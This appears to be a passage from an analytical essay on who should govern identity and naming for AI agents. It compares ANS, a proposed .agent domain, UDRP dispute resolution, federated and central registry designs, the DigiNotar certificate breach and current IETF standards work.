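ANS has a technical steering committee that handles technical direction, governance and escalated decisions, according to *Agent Name Service*. The project belongs to LF Projects, LLC, a company that holds open-source projects for the Linux Foundation, so it is legally separate from its backers. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Backs Open DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* lists Cisco, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Infoblox among the backers.

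But the committee governs a specification and its code, not the services that register agents. GoDaddy runs one of those services and can set its own terms.

The Linux Foundation presented ANS in June as a federated system without "centralized control", according to Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*. GoDaddy's Scott Courtney was only partly right when he argued, in a Linux Foundation announcement about DNS-AID, a related project for finding agents, that the DNS works "because no single operator owns it". The holder of example.com can move the domain from one registrar to another, but Verisign is the only registry for .com, so leaving Verisign means giving up the name. Contracts with ICANN and the US government limit how fast Verisign can raise its price, and these limits protect domain holders at least as much as competition does.

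GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer made the public case for ANS in Fortune, which disclosed that the company had contributed to the standard. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) mainly argues that proprietary systems would divide agents into private silos. This is a reasonable concern, and an open standard would help. But GoDaddy sells domain names, and ANS requires one for every agent.

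The article also overstates what ANS can detect. Sine says it lets a business check whether an agent's owner or software has changed, but the log records only what the publisher declares. In Sine's example, a supplier buys a company's procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. If the supplier declared nothing new, the takeover would go unnoticed.

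CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* also brings up the domain industry's commercial interest. But the industry is backing several rival designs, so no single company is close to controlling agent names.

A group called the Agent Community applied to ICANN on August 12 for ".agent", a new domain ending for agents. In *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026), a contributor describes the 19 months of preparation and 225 written answers that preceded the application. ICANN's standard application fee in this round is $227,000, before any discount. ICANN has yet to decide. If the group succeeds, it will run the registry for names such as `weather.agent`, within ICANN's rules, but nobody will have to use one.

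### Disputes over domain names

Before 1999, a company whose name a stranger had registered as a domain often had to sue, sometimes in another country. That year ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which registrars must include in their contracts with customers for .com and many other endings. The person complaining has to show that:

1. the domain is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark,
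2. the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and
3. the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

An independent panel decides from written arguments, typically in about two months. It can cancel or transfer the domain but can't award money. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the best-known provider of panels, charges $1,500 for a simple case and received more than 6,000 cases in 2024. The policy has no appeal panel, but a holder who loses has ten business days to go to court before the registrar carries out the decision.

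The UDRP shows that a registry can settle disputes across borders without a new law, because everyone who registers a name accepts the procedure by contract. Agent identifiers based on domains inherit this procedure. If an impostor registers a look-alike of the supplier's domain and an ANS name under it, the supplier can use the UDRP to take the domain away. The procedure is far too slow to stop a $50,000 payment, but it eventually ends the impersonation.

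The UDRP works less well for Alice. She has no registered trademark, so she would have to prove that the public already associates the name with her. Her name in the MCP Registry also comes from GitHub, which settles disputes over account names under its own rules. The UDRP doesn't cover malware, so an agent registry would need a separate, much faster procedure for that.

### Accredited registrars

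*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sets out a federated system in unusual detail. A governance authority makes the rules, registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars deal with customers. Each agent gets a permanent number and can also have a readable name, called a handle:

```
urn:aid:global:id-9854187104   permanent number
urn:aid:global:crusty          handle for the same agent
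```

These identifiers belong to running agents and robots, not to software releases. Where possible, the draft ties them to hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, so that someone who wants a thousand well-trusted identities needs a thousand devices.

A registrar must pass yearly audits, be able to check at least three of five kinds of hardware evidence, and hold a bond or insurance to cover the cost of closing down. A registry operator also faces yearly audits and should aim for 99.99% availability, which allows at most 53 minutes of downtime a year. The MCP working group's target of 99.9% allows almost nine hours. Few hobbyists could meet Drake's requirements, but Alice doesn't have to meet them because she only needs to be a customer.

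As a customer, she would get the number free and pay only if she wanted a handle. The shared registry's operator would set handle fees under the authority's policy, and the fees are meant to fund the registry. The hardware rule could cost her more, because each device can support only one identity in a namespace. If she ran five agents on one laptop, she would need four more devices to give them all hardware-backed identities, or about $200 for security keys at about $50 each. She could use software keys instead, but those have the lowest trust level, and some services might refuse them.

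Alice could also act as her own registry, using her own domain. She would then have to publish a description file, issue login tokens, meet the same enrolment standards as the registrars, and send a daily copy of her records to the governance authority in case she disappeared. That is a lot of work for a few agents. She also can't yet do all of it, because no governance authority exists to receive the copies. The shared namespace can't open without that authority either, and Drake leaves others to create the authority.

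Unlike the UDRP, Drake's rule for disputes doesn't let the winner take over the handle. If Acme proves that a stranger has taken `acme`, the authority retires the handle forever. Handles can't be sold or transferred, so a squatter has nothing to gain by taking one. But a competitor could register `acme`, deliberately lose the dispute and leave Acme permanently without its own name. Reserved lists of well-known trademarks would protect large companies from this, but probably not small ones.

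The governance authority would hear complaints about registrars and appeals from companies refused accreditation, but its listed functions don't include appeals from people who lose a handle. Nobody in the system would remove malware. Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". A malicious agent would keep its number and record, and each service would decide whether to deal with it.

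Drake also has a stake in the design. The draft lists 1id.com as Drake's organisation, and 1id.com already issues these identities under its own domain. The draft would let companies like 1id.com compete to run the shared registry. The May version was due to expire on November 24.

### A root platform that checks every package

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) gives much more power to the centre. To publish her weather tool, Alice would create a key pair and a decentralized identifier, describe the tool in a package and submit it to a registrar node. The registrar would check that she controls the identifier and pass the package to the Root platform. The platform would check the registrar's authorisation and the package's digest, and whether the description and web address met its policies. If everything passed, it would issue a signed proof of publication and distribute the package to the services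 where users search.

Alice needs little hardware for this, and a client can require the platform's proof before calling any tool. A central platform could also stop a harmful package from reaching every search service, instead of relying on each one to detect it. But none of these checks shows that the code is safe.

The same platform authorises the registrars, distributes the packages and governs the tags that describe them. If it rejected Alice's tool by mistake, changing registrars wouldn't help, because they all submit to the same root. Another root could give her an alternative, but Xu lists coordination between several roots as unfinished work.

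Governments may also refuse to depend on a root in another country. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The DNS root had a similar problem. The US government oversaw the contract for managing it until 2016, and other governments objected for years.

### The DigiNotar breach

Web certificates show what can go wrong when many authorities can vouch for the same names. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a certificate for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't warn the public. The Google certificate became publicly known in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys to expect for Google's sites.

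Investigators counted 531 false certificates. They found that someone had probably used the one for Google to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, most of them in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by September 20.

Google had no contract with DigiNotar and had done nothing wrong. Browsers accepted certificates for any site from any authority on their lists, so every site's security depended on the weakest authority. Google's engineers responded by designing public certificate logs, and the specification came out in June 2013. Chrome began requiring the logs for all new public certificates in April 2018, almost seven years after the breach.

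The case also shows an advantage of having several authorities. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar because its customers could get certificates elsewhere. If it had been the only authority, dropping it would have cut people off from every secure website.

Browser makers, not a committee of certificate authorities, decided to stop trusting DigiNotar. The makers of AI applications would probably have the same power over agent registries, because a registry matters only if clients accept its answers. Having four federated registries wouldn't prevent capture if most users had one company's application and it accepted only one of the registries.

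### Conflicting answers about one name

Federation can reduce the damage from one bad registry, but only if the registries divide the names between them. Suppose instead that all of them can vouch for any name, as certificate authorities can, and that clients accept an answer from any one. If each of $k$ registries has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

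$$P = 1 - 0.99^k$$

If each registry independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1% for a single registry, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. Adding registries makes it harder for one company to control them all, but easier for an attacker to find one that will give a false answer.

Clients could require three of five registries to agree. With the same 1% risk, the chance that at least three are breached in a year is

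$$P \approx \binom{5}{3} \times 0.01^3 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. In practice it would be higher, because registries that run the same software can have the same security hole. Alice would also have to register with at least three of them and keep their records consistent. If two were slow to record her new key, a single failure among the others could make her tool unusable.

The DNS avoids these conflicts by giving each name one authoritative registry. Alternative roots have tried to compete with it. When ICANN introduced ".biz" in 2001, a smaller root already had its own ".biz", so the same address could lead to different websites depending on the user's settings.

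Drake's design also divides names into namespaces, but the handle `crusty` can belong to one agent in `global` and another in `com.1id`. Software can tell the two apart by their full names, but a person who sees only "crusty" can't. Drake recommends showing the namespace too, but leaves the exact display for company namespaces to future work.

Registries that divide the names among themselves can also disagree about whether a tool is harmful. One could mark Alice's tool as malware while another listed it as safe. Clients could follow the most cautious registry, but then a single mistaken or corrupt registry could block any tool.

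Federation prevents a single body from capturing every name, but it doesn't protect a publisher from the registry that controls the publisher's name, as .com shows. It seems best to give each name one registry, let publishers choose among registrars, and share malware warnings and their evidence across all registries, so that clients and appeal panels can check the warnings.

### The standards process

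The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, now has a working group on finding agents, called DAWN. The October 22 version of its approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), lists the group as active but excludes most questions of trust and identity management for agents, tools and skills from its first phase.

The group grew out of a session in Vienna on July 21. The minutes, published by the IETF (2026), record wide disagreement about what the group should do. Some participants wanted its work to cover trust, because a search of the whole internet could return malicious agents. Others thought searching the whole internet was an unsolvable problem and wanted to stay within one organisation. Eric Rescorla called the choice of the DNS a "comically premature question". Steven Mih, who builds such systems, said that many developers have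 no domain name and asked the group not to treat them as second-class citizens.

In August, Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, blocked the draft charter. He asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the whole internet, according to the IETF ballot record. The approved version covers discovery within a local network, within a single organisation, and between parties that already have a trust relationship. Danyliw also objected that the working group only had to "consider" confidentiality and integrity. The charter now requires integrity for all discovery information, but that requirement no longer mentions confidentiality.

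The group is more likely to finish because its scope is narrow. The IETF's draft timetable has the protocol due in December 2027. It will cover how a client finds `weather.example.com`, but not who settles a dispute over the name. Another IETF group, WIMSE, was adopting a draft on agent identity and authorisation in August.

AUDIT is a separate proposal for tracing what agents do for their users across several services. The IETF declined a first request for a session in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda listed it as a non-working-group session, with 30 minutes to discuss the scope and a draft charter, so AUDIT was still a proposal when the meeting began. A record of an agent's actions could help an appeal panel, but AUDIT wouldn't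 create the panel.

Other bodies are working on agents too, including the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

### What ANS still has to settle

ANS can use the DNS to establish who holds example.com, but that settles only part of name allocation. If several organisations run registration authorities, someone has to decide which of them may register agents, and whose record counts when one lists a release as active and another has revoked it. A platform and its customer may also disagree about who controls an agent registered under the platform's domain.

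The question of fees is also unsettled. Each new version needs a new registration, so even a $1 fee per registration would cost a developer who releases a version every working day about $250 a year. A yearly fee per agent would avoid this.

ANS also has no equivalent of the UDRP for its own decisions. If an authority refused to register the supplier's agent or wrongly revoked it, the supplier could try another authority or go to court. The steering committee could hear such cases as "escalated decisions", but its members may work for companies that compete with the supplier. An outside panel would be more credible, but it would have to rule quickly, because a supplier whose payment agent is offline for two months may have lost its customers by the time it wins.

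The most important open question is probably who maintains the roots of trust. A client needs a list of the private certificate authorities and log keys to accept, and ANS software already installs one such authority's certificate for its users. Whoever maintains that list can admit a new authority or remove a bad one, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. ANS should publish its rules for admitting and removing authorities before it has many of them, including how quickly an authority must report a break-in and how its customers can move elsewhere.
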